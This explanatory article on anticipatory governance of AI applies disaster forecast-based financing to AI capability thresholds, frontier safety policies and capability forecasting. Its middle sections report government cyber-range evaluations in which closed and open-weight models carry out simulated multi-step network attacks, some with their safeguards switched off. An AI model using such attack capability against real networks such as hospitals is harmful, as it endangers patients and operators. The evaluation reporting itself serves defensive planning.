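# Anticipatory governance of AI: acting on capability forecasts before thresholds are crossed

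## What acting on a forecast means, and where the practice comes from

Anticipatory governance of AI, in its narrow sense, means deciding in advance what to do, who will do it and how to fund it if a forecast shows that AI systems will probably reach a dangerous level of ability. Work begins in response to the forecast, before anyone has observed the ability. Disaster managers have used this approach for floods, storms and droughts for about a decade. They call it anticipatory action, which means acting on a forecast before a harmful event or its main effects, with a plan and funds agreed on beforehand.

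A government or company worried about a danger from AI can respond after harm occurs, when a dangerous capability is observed, or when one is forecast. Take the fear that AI models will teach novices to make chemical or biological weapons. Governments can restrict such models after somebody has used one in an attack. They can require safeguards once testers find a model able to guide a novice through the work. Or they can have developers start on the safeguards once it is probable that such a model will exist within, say, a year. Acting earlier leaves more time to prepare, but with less certainty about the danger. After an attack nobody doubts the danger, but people have already died. Those who act on a forecast will sometimes spend money on a danger that arrives years late or not at all.

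Leading AI developers built their first safety rules around observed capabilities. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky calls such rules if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer delays deployment or development if they are not ready. His example of a triggering capability, or "tripwire", is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that they have a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He suggests a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and says a substantial chance might be anything above 10 per cent. In this example, a developer may offer such a model only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and must store the model's weights, the learned parameters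 needed to run it, where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot do both should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

People who disagree about the future can agree on such a rule. Those who expect the capability soon can expect the safeguards soon, and those who think it will never come commit to little more than running tests. But safeguards can take a long time to develop, and a developer that discovers the capability in a finished model has to hold the model back while it builds them. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer, so that the commitment takes effect when tests suggest that the tripwire is near. In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic planned to test its models at every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of the scale of training, and aimed for a sixfold safety buffer.

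A buffer still depends on measuring an existing model. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 promised that the company would harden its security if it reached, or was "forecasted to reach", a high level of risk. This is in effect a forecast trigger, though the clause gives no probability and doesn't say who makes the forecast. Karnofsky uses forecasts more loosely. A company that expects to reach the tripwire in a given number of years can hire and plan accordingly, but its binding duty still depends on the state of the model. He also thinks that harms that build up through many small incidents may be too hard to foresee, and that noticing and reacting to them may work better than any prior commitment.

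### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster managers divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. In a flood, the hazard is the river rising over its banks. Exposure is what the water can reach, such as the households, wells and latrines on the flood plain. Vulnerability is how badly they suffer when the water reaches them. A family with water purification tablets and a reinforced latrine may stay healthy while its neighbours catch dysentery from the same water. Disaster managers can reduce exposure by moving the village, or vulnerability by handing out tablets, without changing the hazard.

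In AI the hazard is a capability, such as the ability to break into computer networks without human help. Exposure is the set of networks an attacker could reach with it and the people who depend on them. Vulnerability is how much an attack would harm each of them. An operator with tested backups might lose a day's work, while one without them might lose its records. The Carnegie Endowment primer makes the same point about biological weapons, where the danger does not depend on the AI model alone because strict control of precursor materials and of technologies such as DNA synthesis could make a weapon infeasible even for someone with expert advice.

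The comparison with floods has limits. An AI developer can delay or speed up its models in response to a forecast about them, whereas a forecast has no effect on rainfall. An open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, also remains available permanently because nobody can withdraw the copies, while a flood eventually recedes.

### From unheeded warnings to forecast-based financing

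Anticipatory action grew out of frustration with warnings that went unheeded. Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues (2015), in *Forecast-based financing*, observed that weather and climate forecasts can show a heightened risk of disaster but rarely lead anyone to act. Their starkest case was Somalia in 2011, where forecasters gave eleven months of early warning, including a specific famine warning three months ahead. During several of those months, donors covered only 47 per cent of the humanitarian appeal. Within two months of famine being declared, they had given more than the original request, but by then conditions were so much worse that the appeal nearly doubled. In general, about 88 per cent of humanitarian money arrived only after a disaster had begun to take effect.

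*The Long Road to Acting Ahead* (Jaime, Tozier de la Poterie and colleagues, 2026) traces these failures to gaps in communication, local capacity, financing and political will, so better forecasts alone would not have prevented them. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues also point to incentives. An official who acts on a warning that comes to nothing takes the blame, and where no one has a clear duty to act, waiting is safer for the official's career. In 1995 the Netherlands evacuated about 200,000 people after a flood warning, but the dykes held.

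Their answer was a system with four working parts:

- a forecast with some demonstrated skill for the place and the hazard;
- a trigger, meaning a forecast probability, chosen beforehand, at which action starts;
- an action that people can finish in the time the forecast allows, and whose cost suits the probability;
- a preparedness fund that pays out when the forecast reaches the trigger.

Written operating procedures specify the action, its cost and the person responsible for each forecast level. Naming a person matters because people can find a warning useful and still not act on it. In a trial in England and Wales in 2008 and 2009, 86 per cent of the emergency responders who received experimental alerts of extreme rainfall called them useful, but only 59 per cent reported doing anything because of them. Agreeing on the trigger in advance also lets people argue about whether a risk deserves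 money before anyone is under pressure to spend or refuse.

The Red Cross tried the method on floods in Uganda and Togo with German support and small funds of €100,000 for Uganda and €50,000 for Togo. The method was first used for real in November 2015, after a forecast of rising water in Uganda's Teso area. The Uganda Red Cross handed out just under 5,000 preparedness items in Kapelebyong, according to the Climate Centre's *‘Humanitarian history’ made as Uganda Red Cross launches forecast-based financing for real* (2015). The items were meant to prevent waterborne disease, and the flood did come, according to *Ugandan early flood warning system triggers pre-disaster humanitarian action* (2015).

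The distribution had a partial precedent, although that article presents it as the first time the Red Cross had acted before a disaster on a scientific forecast of flood risk. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues report that in 2008 the Red Cross federation's West Africa office bought supplies on a seasonal forecast of heavy rain, which cut the wait for them from about 40 days to two. The Uganda scheme was new in having a standing fund with a procedure attached. One flood that came as forecast cannot show how often such a trigger will be right. The designers expected some false alarms and budgeted for them.

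The practice has grown considerably since then. Humanitarian organisations use "framework" to mean a standing agreement that fixes triggers, actions, financing and decision-making before a warning arrives. According to the Anticipation Hub's *Anticipatory action reached 9.6 million people in 2025* (2026), organisations had 262 active frameworks in 2025, most of them for floods, droughts and tropical storms, up from 154 the year before. They activated frameworks 146 times in 54 countries, released almost $120 million and reached 9.6 million people.

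These totals come from the organisations that do the work, and the count of people is generous. It includes people reached by an early warning, according to the Anticipation Hub's *Notes for Tables A1 A2 and A3*, and some humanitarian organisations would not regard them as direct beneficiaries. Activations rose every year, from 47 in 2022 to 98 in 2023, 121 in 2024 and 146 in 2025, but funding did not. It rose from $53.8 million in 2022 to $198 million in 2023, then fell by $87.3 million in 2024, according to PreventionWeb's *Anticipatory action in 2024*. The 2025 total is still well below the 2023 peak.

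The record is relevant to AI because it shows that institutions will release money on the basis of a probability when they have agreed on the terms first. It provides less evidence about whether AI forecasts would be good enough. Flood forecasters can check their predictions against past floods on the same rivers, but a new AI capability has no earlier occurrences to check against.

### A broader meaning of the same term

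Many writers on technology policy use "anticipatory governance" in a wider sense, associated with the political scientist David Guston, that covers foresight about emerging technologies, public participation in shaping them, and regulation that can adapt. The OECD's *How anticipatory governance can lead to AI policies* applies the five elements of the organisation's 2024 framework to AI. Under that framework, governments should settle on guiding values, gather strategic intelligence (for instance, by tracking AI incidents and studying long-term effects), involve stakeholders while they can still influence the outcome, regulate in an agile way, and co-operate across borders. Agile regulation includes "sandboxes", in which regulators let firms test new ideas for a limited time under controlled conditions.

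A ministry could do all of this well and still not know what to do when a forecast worsens, because none of the five elements specifies a probability, an action or a sum of money. The narrow practice still needs the broad one. Somebody has to gather the intelligence that forecasters use, and the people whom a false alarm would harm have a fair claim to be heard before anyone sets the trigger.

### Capability thresholds and frontier safety policies

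A capability threshold is a defined level of AI ability at which a developer or government judges stronger safeguards or other measures necessary. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, explains that developers use these levels as a proxy for risk, presuming that a model above the level poses an unacceptable danger without protective measures. In disaster management terms, a capability threshold therefore mainly measures hazard, though less exactly than a river gauge does. OpenAI's 2023 framework, for example, referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, and reasonable observers could disagree about whether a given model provides it. Pistillo proposes that standards bodies list the "precursory capabilities" of each dangerous ability, meaning the smaller skills a model must have before it can have that ability. Testers could check these more easily,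 and he suggests that the list could also serve as a rough forecasting tool. It would help establish how much is still missing, but a trigger depends on how long the missing skills will take to develop, which is a separate question.

In a frontier safety policy, an AI company sets thresholds in advance for when it could be too dangerous to continue without further safeguards. It commits to applying those safeguards or, if they prove insufficient, to halting development and deployment. Anthropic announced the first such policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind in 2024. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish similar frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. Companies have since revised their policies and used them to make decisions about actual models. The policies began as voluntary promises, and Pistillo surveys critics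 who found them too vague for outsiders to verify. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, did not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and he wanted regulation to take over in the long run.

AI progress is so fast that waiting to observe a capability before acting can leave too little time to prepare for it. When OpenAI published its framework, GPT-4 was its latest public model. Little more than a year later, Pistillo judged that the company's newer models, o1 and o3, had outpaced the document and displayed dangerous capabilities that it did not cover. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute put the doubling time of one common yardstick at about four months. That yardstick, measured by the nonprofit METR, is the length of task that AI models complete at a given success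 rate. If that pace holds, a developer or ministry that needs a year to prepare a safeguard will finish almost three doublings after it began. A company can delay releasing its own model until the safeguard is ready. But if another developer has meanwhile released an equally capable open-weight model, the delay will not keep the capability out of use, and only those who began preparing on a forecast will be ready.

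## Choose the actions first and count the time they need

Five days' warning of a flood is enough for a farmer to move cattle off a flood plain, but not enough for an engineer to raise the dyke. Whether a forecast comes early enough depends on the action, so a forecast-based plan should start with the action. The planner picks something that would reduce the harm, counts the time from the decision to the finished work, and then looks for a forecast with at least that much lead time. A planner who starts from the forecast may settle for an action that fits the lead time, such as printing leaflets, because the more useful work takes too long.

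Besides the work itself, the count has to include the time it takes to read the forecast, release the money, sign contracts and reach the people concerned. Those people then need time to use what they receive. For example, a family that receives cash to protect its goats still has to move them before they are safe.

### The anticipation gap

Thompson and Gibbins (2026), in *Managing basis risks effectively*, describe the opportunity to act as a window between the minimum time an action needs (A) and the longest time ahead at which a forecast is confident enough to act on (F). If F is longer than A, an organisation can wait for a confident forecast and still finish with F − A to spare. If A is longer, there is what they call an anticipation gap, and an organisation that waits for a confident forecast will finish late by A − F.

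Until recently, tropical cyclones mostly fell into this gap because they often leave two or three days for action, and relief agencies took longer than that to start. The agencies have since sped up their procedures and now have a short time to act before a cyclone hits.

Thompson and Gibbins give three ways to close a gap:

- Shorten the time needed, by automating the trigger, writing operating plans beforehand, storing supplies close to where people will need them, or keeping only the actions that are quick to finish.
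- Accept a less confident forecast, which comes earlier but brings more false alarms.
- Improve the forecast, which takes research and is usually outside the control of those who plan the action.

They suggest using weak triggers for cheap, low-regret work such as programmes to raise awareness of a risk. Every choice leaves some basis risk, the risk that the trigger's result does not match what happens. Their paper is conceptual and draws on six interviews and 28 survey responses from practitioners, a sample they do not claim is representative.

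### Two triggers on the Jamuna River

In July 2020 the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, sent cash to households in northern Bangladesh before one of the worst floods in decades. Its plan had two triggers, both tied to the gauging station at Bahadurabad on the Jamuna River. *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) sets out the rules.

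The readiness trigger required a forecast, ten days ahead, of a more than 50 per cent chance that the river would exceed 100,000 cubic metres a second, a one-in-five-year flow, over three consecutive days. Reaching it committed WFP only to preparing. The activation trigger, which released the money, required the government's five-day forecast to put the water at least 0.85 metres above the official danger level of 19.5 metres. It did not specify a probability.

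The river reached the readiness trigger on 4 July and the activation trigger on 11 July. WFP made its first and largest round of payments on 14 July, three days before the forecast peak at the gauge. Smaller rounds followed on 15, 16, 18 and 30 July, so some of the cash came after that peak. Away from the gauge, the water peaked at different times, most commonly on 22 July. *The Importance of Being Early* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the evaluation, reports that the cash arrived on average seven days before the water was highest in the recipient's own area.

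Each household received 4,500 taka, about $53, or roughly two weeks' spending on food. The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund paid for 23,434 households, about 100,000 people. German and Korean money brought the total to about 145,000 people, according to the Anticipation Hub's *Generating evidence on the impact of WFP's anticipatory cash transfers*.

WFP could pay within three days of activation because it had already done the slow work of listing vulnerable households, agreeing on a source of funds and making a plan. After the severe flood of 2019, by contrast, the fund approved the money 35 days after the peak, and households received cash about 100 days after the peak.

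In 2020, WFP had time to sign a contract with only one of Bangladesh's 16 digital-wallet companies, bKash, so it could pay only people with a working bKash account. It aimed to help 40,000 households and reached 38,000 by phone, but paid little more than 23,000. A contract with a second company, signed before the flood season, would probably have let WFP pay many more households with the same forecast.

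### What the early cash achieved

The evaluators used the excluded households as a comparison group. WFP had not assigned the cash at random, but the households it left out came from the same lists, and often the same villages, as those it paid. The evaluators argued that having an active bKash account was largely a matter of chance, since most families used digital wallets and accounts lapsed for routine reasons such as a changed SIM card. They surveyed about 9,000 households by phone 10 to 12 weeks after the payments.

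In the 2026 version, Pople and colleagues report modest gains across several outcomes. About four percentage points more of the households selected for cash said their children had eaten at least three meals the day before, compared with 80 per cent of comparison households. Average life satisfaction rose by 0.38 points from a very low 2.03 on a ten-point scale. Before the flood peak, 17 per cent of comparison households had evacuated livestock and 38 per cent had bought food, and the cash raised each figure by about four points. Selected households also lost fewer assets.

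The largest effect was on hunger during the flood. In the comparison group, 29 per cent recalled an adult going a whole day without food, and the figure was 18 percentage points lower among households selected for cash. Interviewers asked about this only in December, in a smaller second survey, so the answers rely on memories from five months earlier.

Some findings changed between the two versions. In 2021 Pople and colleagues found better adult diets and less costly borrowing after three months, but no significant increase in the number of steps people took to prepare. The 2026 version shows the reverse on all three. The 2021 version counted households as treated if they reported receiving the cash, while the 2026 version counted them as treated if WFP had selected them. The improvements in children's meals and life satisfaction appear in both versions, so they are safer to rely on than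 any account of how the cash worked. When the evaluators looked only at people with no schooling, to remove a small difference in education between the groups, the effects on preparation and asset loss were no longer statistically significant.

Pople and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation cannot show whether $53 before a flood does more good than $53 just after it, because it compares early cash with no cash. They tested whether each extra day of notice helped, and found hints of a benefit that disappeared once they corrected for the number of outcomes examined. The advantage of early cash is clearest in comparison with the 2019 response, because families had the money about three months sooner.

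Estimates of the overall return are also uncertain. *Future Fit*, the Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre's review of the evidence (Stephens, Young and colleagues, 2026), conservatively estimates $1.30 to $3 in avoided losses and added benefits for each dollar spent. Other estimates reach $7 or more. Few studies have measured the return robustly, and only a handful of the more than 20 studies on health and well-being tested and reported how robust their findings were. The Climate Centre also helped to develop the Bangladesh scheme, so it has a stake in the answer. A cautious reader can take the lower range as evidence that acting early on weather forecasts often pays. But these ratios come from work such as feeding families and protecting livestock, and they do not measure what a government would gain by patching software or training inspectors.

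### What a false alarm would cost

Bangladesh had very accurate river forecasts, and a false alarm there would have done little harm, because the money would still have gone to poor families who spent most of it on food. Actions that do little harm after a false alarm can start on a fairly weak forecast. Others need more certainty, so it helps to sort actions by how much certainty they need before choosing a trigger.

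A no-regret action is worth doing even if the forecast event never comes. For a hospital, such actions include listing all its software, keeping backups offline and testing whether staff can restore records from them, because criminals already attack hospitals. Most patching is also a no-regret action, but staff have to test updates first because they can disrupt medical devices.

A reversible action has drawbacks, but those who take it can stop or undo it. A ministry can keep contractors on standby for three months and then release them. An AI developer can limit a new model to selected customers and widen access later. But a developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, so if it is unsure of the danger, it keeps more options by waiting.

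Some actions are expensive and hard to undo. A hospital that replaces its scanners because they cannot run secure software will not get the money back. A new licensing law may burden an industry for years before a parliament revisits it. Such actions are worth starting only when the harm is more likely, or the loss they would prevent is larger, than would justify a cheap, reversible action.

Costly actions are often slow too, so they must start while the forecast is still weak. Splitting them into stages helps. WFP made phone calls at the first trigger and spent the relief money only at the second. A government could likewise draft a law and train inspectors on an early signal, then wait for a stronger signal before deciding whether to bring the law into force.

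### How long AI-related actions have taken

Public records show roughly how much time to allow. The intervals below include political delay and time when nobody treated the matter as urgent, so they are longer than the minimum.

- Securing model weights: Anthropic described a stronger security standard for more dangerous models in September 2023 and put it into effect in May 2025, 20 months later.
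- Patching software: Microsoft released a fix for a serious Windows flaw in March 2017. Two months later the WannaCry ransomware used that flaw to disrupt about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England, where many computers still lacked the fix or ran versions of Windows that Microsoft no longer supported.
- Screening DNA orders: In April 2024 the White House published a framework for checking orders of synthetic DNA for dangerous sequences. It gave federally funded buyers about a year before they had to use suppliers that followed it. In May 2025, days after that date, a new administration ordered officials to revise or replace the framework.
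- Staffing a public body: The British government announced a taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023 and turned it into what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI) that November. AISI tests models but has no power to regulate them, and a regulator would also need a legal basis.
- Passing a law: The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. It entered into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later.

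The AI Act took about 40 months from proposal to entry into force. If the four-month doubling in task length continues, a law that took as long would arrive after ten doublings. No forecaster could predict with much confidence what models will be able to do by then. The anticipation gap for legislation is therefore likely to remain wide, and governments will have to rely on general powers they can use quickly. Patching takes months rather than years, so a forecast is more likely to come early enough.

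### An upstream gauge for hospitals

A hypothetical health ministry calculates that it needs nine months to patch the software in its hospitals. It wants to finish before openly downloadable AI models can carry out a whole network attack, from an initial foothold to control of the system, without human help. It worries about these open-weight models in particular because their developers cannot monitor users or ban attackers.

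The ministry can get early warning of what open-weight models will be able to do by watching the most capable closed models, which run only on systems their developers control. Open-weight models have so far followed them. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the delay at four to seven months for two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It had been six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

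AISI ran GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a flaw in a program. It did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested it on The Last Ones, a "cyber range", which is a simulated network that a model tries to take over. The range has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges than short tasks.

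The ministry can treat the first closed model to finish the range as its upstream reading. If an open-weight model follows four to seven months later, the ministry has that long to act, but patching takes nine months. The anticipation gap is two to five months:

- with a seven-month delay, patching must start 9 − 7 = 2 months before the first closed model finishes the range;
- with a four-month delay, it must start 9 − 4 = 5 months before.

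The invented ministry therefore needs either a forecast of when the upstream result will come or a shorter programme, because waiting to observe that result would leave too little time.

The ministry could shorten the programme by dividing it up. If it can patch the internet-facing systems and those that hold patient records in four months, that work fits within even the shortest delay in AISI's estimate and can wait for the upstream reading. The remaining systems still need an earlier start. Signing contracts in advance would save more time, as a second wallet company would have helped WFP. Some of the work, such as listing the software and testing backups, needs no trigger.

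The ministry could also look for an earlier signal by tracking how many of the 32 steps models complete before any can finish. A model that completes 20 is presumably closer than one that completes 10. But AI models can improve in jumps. Two closed models from April 2026 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since AISI began testing, and AISI warned that its estimate of the delay could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would match them.

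### What happened when models reached the gauge

AISI reported the upstream measurement in April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations, was the first model to finish the range, doing so in three of ten attempts and completing an average of 22 steps.

An open-weight model followed sooner than the estimated delay implied. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber exploits* reports that the model finished the range in one of ten attempts. If Moonshot published the weights on schedule, the open-weight model crossed the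 threshold less than four months after the closed one.

To finish by 27 July 2026, the invented ministry had to start by late October 2025. If it had correctly forecast the April result and started five months ahead, it would have finished in August, slightly late. Starting two months ahead would have meant finishing in November, and waiting for AISI's April report would have meant patching until January 2027.

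Whether Kimi K3 crossed the ministry's threshold depends on how the threshold is defined. If it is a model that usually succeeds, Kimi K3 had not crossed it. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, well behind Mythos Preview, while the strongest closed models finished the range six or seven times in ten. In a separate test of 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious level of attack, running its own code on the target. The leading US models did so on 20 of the flaws.

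The argument for counting a single success is that an attacker can try again cheaply. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt on its range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But failed attempts against a real hospital may alert its defenders. The range had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, and its builders had planted a path to the goal, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The model also began with access to the network. A hospital with good monitoring is a harder target than the range, but a small clinic with old software and no network monitoring may not be. The ministry should therefore write the required success rate and the type of network into its threshold before the results come in. One success in ten is a reasonable rate for its weakest sites.

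To gauge the threat to better-defended hospitals, the ministry needs a harder test. AISI spent five months building a harder cyber range called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two closed models in its title had solved it in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had strong security controls and no deliberately planted attack path.

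The test conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, no human or AI team was responding to the attack, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not regard the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. It still advised organisations to reassess their resilience, take old systems offline and treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. For a hospital, the reassessment is a no-regret action, and disconnecting an old system is at least reversible.

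Test results are also published after the capability they measure already exists. AISI's four-to-seven-month delay is the time between model release dates, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, almost three months before the Zero Energy results came out. If the same delay holds, a comparable open-weight model could appear one to four months after AISI's report. The invented ministry needs nine months for patching, so it would have had to start five to eight months before that report to finish in time.

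## Choose a capability forecast and test its record

The hypothetical health ministry knows how long its patching takes, and it now needs a forecast of when the first closed model will finish AISI's cyber range. It probably won't find that exact forecast, because AI forecasters mostly predict the length of tasks models will complete, their benchmark scores, or when they will match humans at most kinds of work. The ministry has to choose a forecast that bears on its own threshold and check how accurate similar forecasts have been.

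### Where the forecasts come from

The simplest method is to measure past models and extend the trend. The best-known example is METR's time horizon, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an estimate. It then runs an AI model several times on every task and fits a curve to the results. If h is the model's horizon and t is the length of the task, the chance of success is

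p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is 50 per cent, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. The 80 per cent horizon is shorter. If β is 1, it is a quarter of h.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The horizon also averages over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

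Other organisations follow different trends. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into its Capabilities Index, a single scale that can still place new models once they score near the maximum on older tests. AISI applies the task-length method only to cyber tasks, which are closer to a hospital's concerns.

A second source is human judgement. The Forecasting Research Institute collects dates and probabilities from panels of specialists and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects) and reports the medians. Platforms such as Metaculus let anyone make a forecast, combine the answers and score them once the outcome is known. AI systems can also make forecasts, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that they now equal the best humans on ordinary questions.

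The AI Futures Project builds scenarios and models of how AI might speed up its own development. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes one such scenario in detail, drawing on trend extrapolations, war games and expert feedback. Many readers took the title as a prediction of the date. Kokotajlo and colleagues later explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year, and that their medians were somewhat later.

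In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. The term means, roughly, AI so capable that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. As recently as August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50 per cent chance of reaching that point before 2029.

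They changed their minds mainly because of an investigation by METR, which spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. On Anthropic's own index of test results, the yearly gain rose from about 15 points to about 29. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the speed-up ranged from 1.1 times, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9 times when METR changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the tests.

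The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that timelines have shortened but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He adds that small changes in the rate of acceleration can move the date a great deal. A planner could reasonably treat the AI Futures forecast as a reason to prepare for a fast year, but the forecast alone would be a poor trigger.

### An extrapolation to a 40-hour task

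Extending a trend takes only a starting value and a doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a horizon of 320 minutes. A 40-hour task, about a working week, takes 2,400 minutes, which is 7.5 times as long. To reach 40 hours, the horizon has to double about 2.9 times (log₂ 7.5).

METR gives three doubling times, depending on how far back the trend goes. In March 2026 it corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons. The correction lowered them by up to 20 per cent, and the last column assumes the full cut for Opus 4.5.

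| Models included | Doubling time | 40 hours, starting from 320 minutes | 40 hours, starting from 256 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | August 2026 | September 2026 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | December 2026 | January 2027 |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | June 2027 | August 2027 |

The choice of doubling time moves the date by ten months, while the correction moves it by only four to nine weeks. METR's uncertainty about the starting value also matters more than the correction. Its confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. With a doubling time of 131 days, starting from the top of that interval puts the date in July 2026, and starting from the bottom puts it in April 2027. That nine-month gap is as long as the invented ministry's whole patching programme.

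There was a reasonable case for the slower trends. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that the fast pace would ease in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) made up a sizeable share of computing spending. Developers would then be unable to speed up progress just by shifting more of their budget into it.

In November 2026 METR published new measurements that used much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. OpenAI began releasing Astra in early September, 283 days after Opus 4.5 came out, so the horizon doubled about every 97 days between the two releases. The 89-day trend was close, and the 196-day trend was about nine months late.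 Doubling every 3.6 months is tenfold growth in a year, so the predicted slowdown had not appeared.

This comparison is approximate. METR used a different set of tasks in November, so the two measurements are not on quite the same scale, and "about a working week" is a rounded figure.

### How past forecasts have done

Anyone can test a trend by checking it against past results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes. METR's published doubling time was then 196 days, and at that rate models would have reached 320 minutes in June 2026. Opus 4.5 reached that level in November 2025, more than six months sooner.

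People who knew the data well also underestimated progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee describes forecasts made in January 2026, when the long-run trend pointed to a time horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. A month later, METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and the forecasts already felt "much too conservative". AISI first estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete doubled every eight months. It then revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and later models exceeded that faster trend too.

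Expert panels have predicted even slower progress on some questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The median superforecaster said 2035 and the median expert said 2030. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025.

Forecasts of more distant events can be tested only by whether they agree with one another over time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), describes two surveys of AI researchers a year apart. The median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047, so at least one of the two medians must be wrong by more than six years.

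The choice of method can matter more than new evidence. *Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?* compares two forecasts of human-level AI made before ChatGPT. One forecaster reasoned from how long the field had gone without success since it began in 1956 and arrived at a median of 2072. Kokotajlo reasoned from growth in computing power and arrived at 2034. Neither date has come, though most forecasters have since moved towards the earlier one. According to the post, superforecasters' skill on other subjects also may not carry over to the AI questions that matter most for policy.

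Researchers did not expect the acceleration of 2026 either. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted that AI would speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 that year, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, but then estimated a factor of about two.

But forecasters do not always correct their forecasts in the same direction. Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus users' forecasts for general AI had dropped from about 50 years away to about five by 2025. By July 2026, the platform's date for the first general AI system was October 2032, so it had moved later even as models improved faster on tests. The later date may be right, because the question requires much more than good test scores.

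Forecasts in this record have tended to predict test results later than they happened, so a planner can give the recent fast trend more weight than the long-run average. Assuming that every future forecast will be late by the same amount would be riskier, because that assumes the acceleration will continue.

### Saturated tests and disputed scores

A trigger also needs a measurement that people will still accept when it is time to apply it. AI tests saturate when the best models pass almost everything in them, so the results no longer show how capable those models are. Sarma and colleagues find that leading tests often saturate within two years of release. A government that ties a three-year plan to one test should expect to replace the test before the plan ends.

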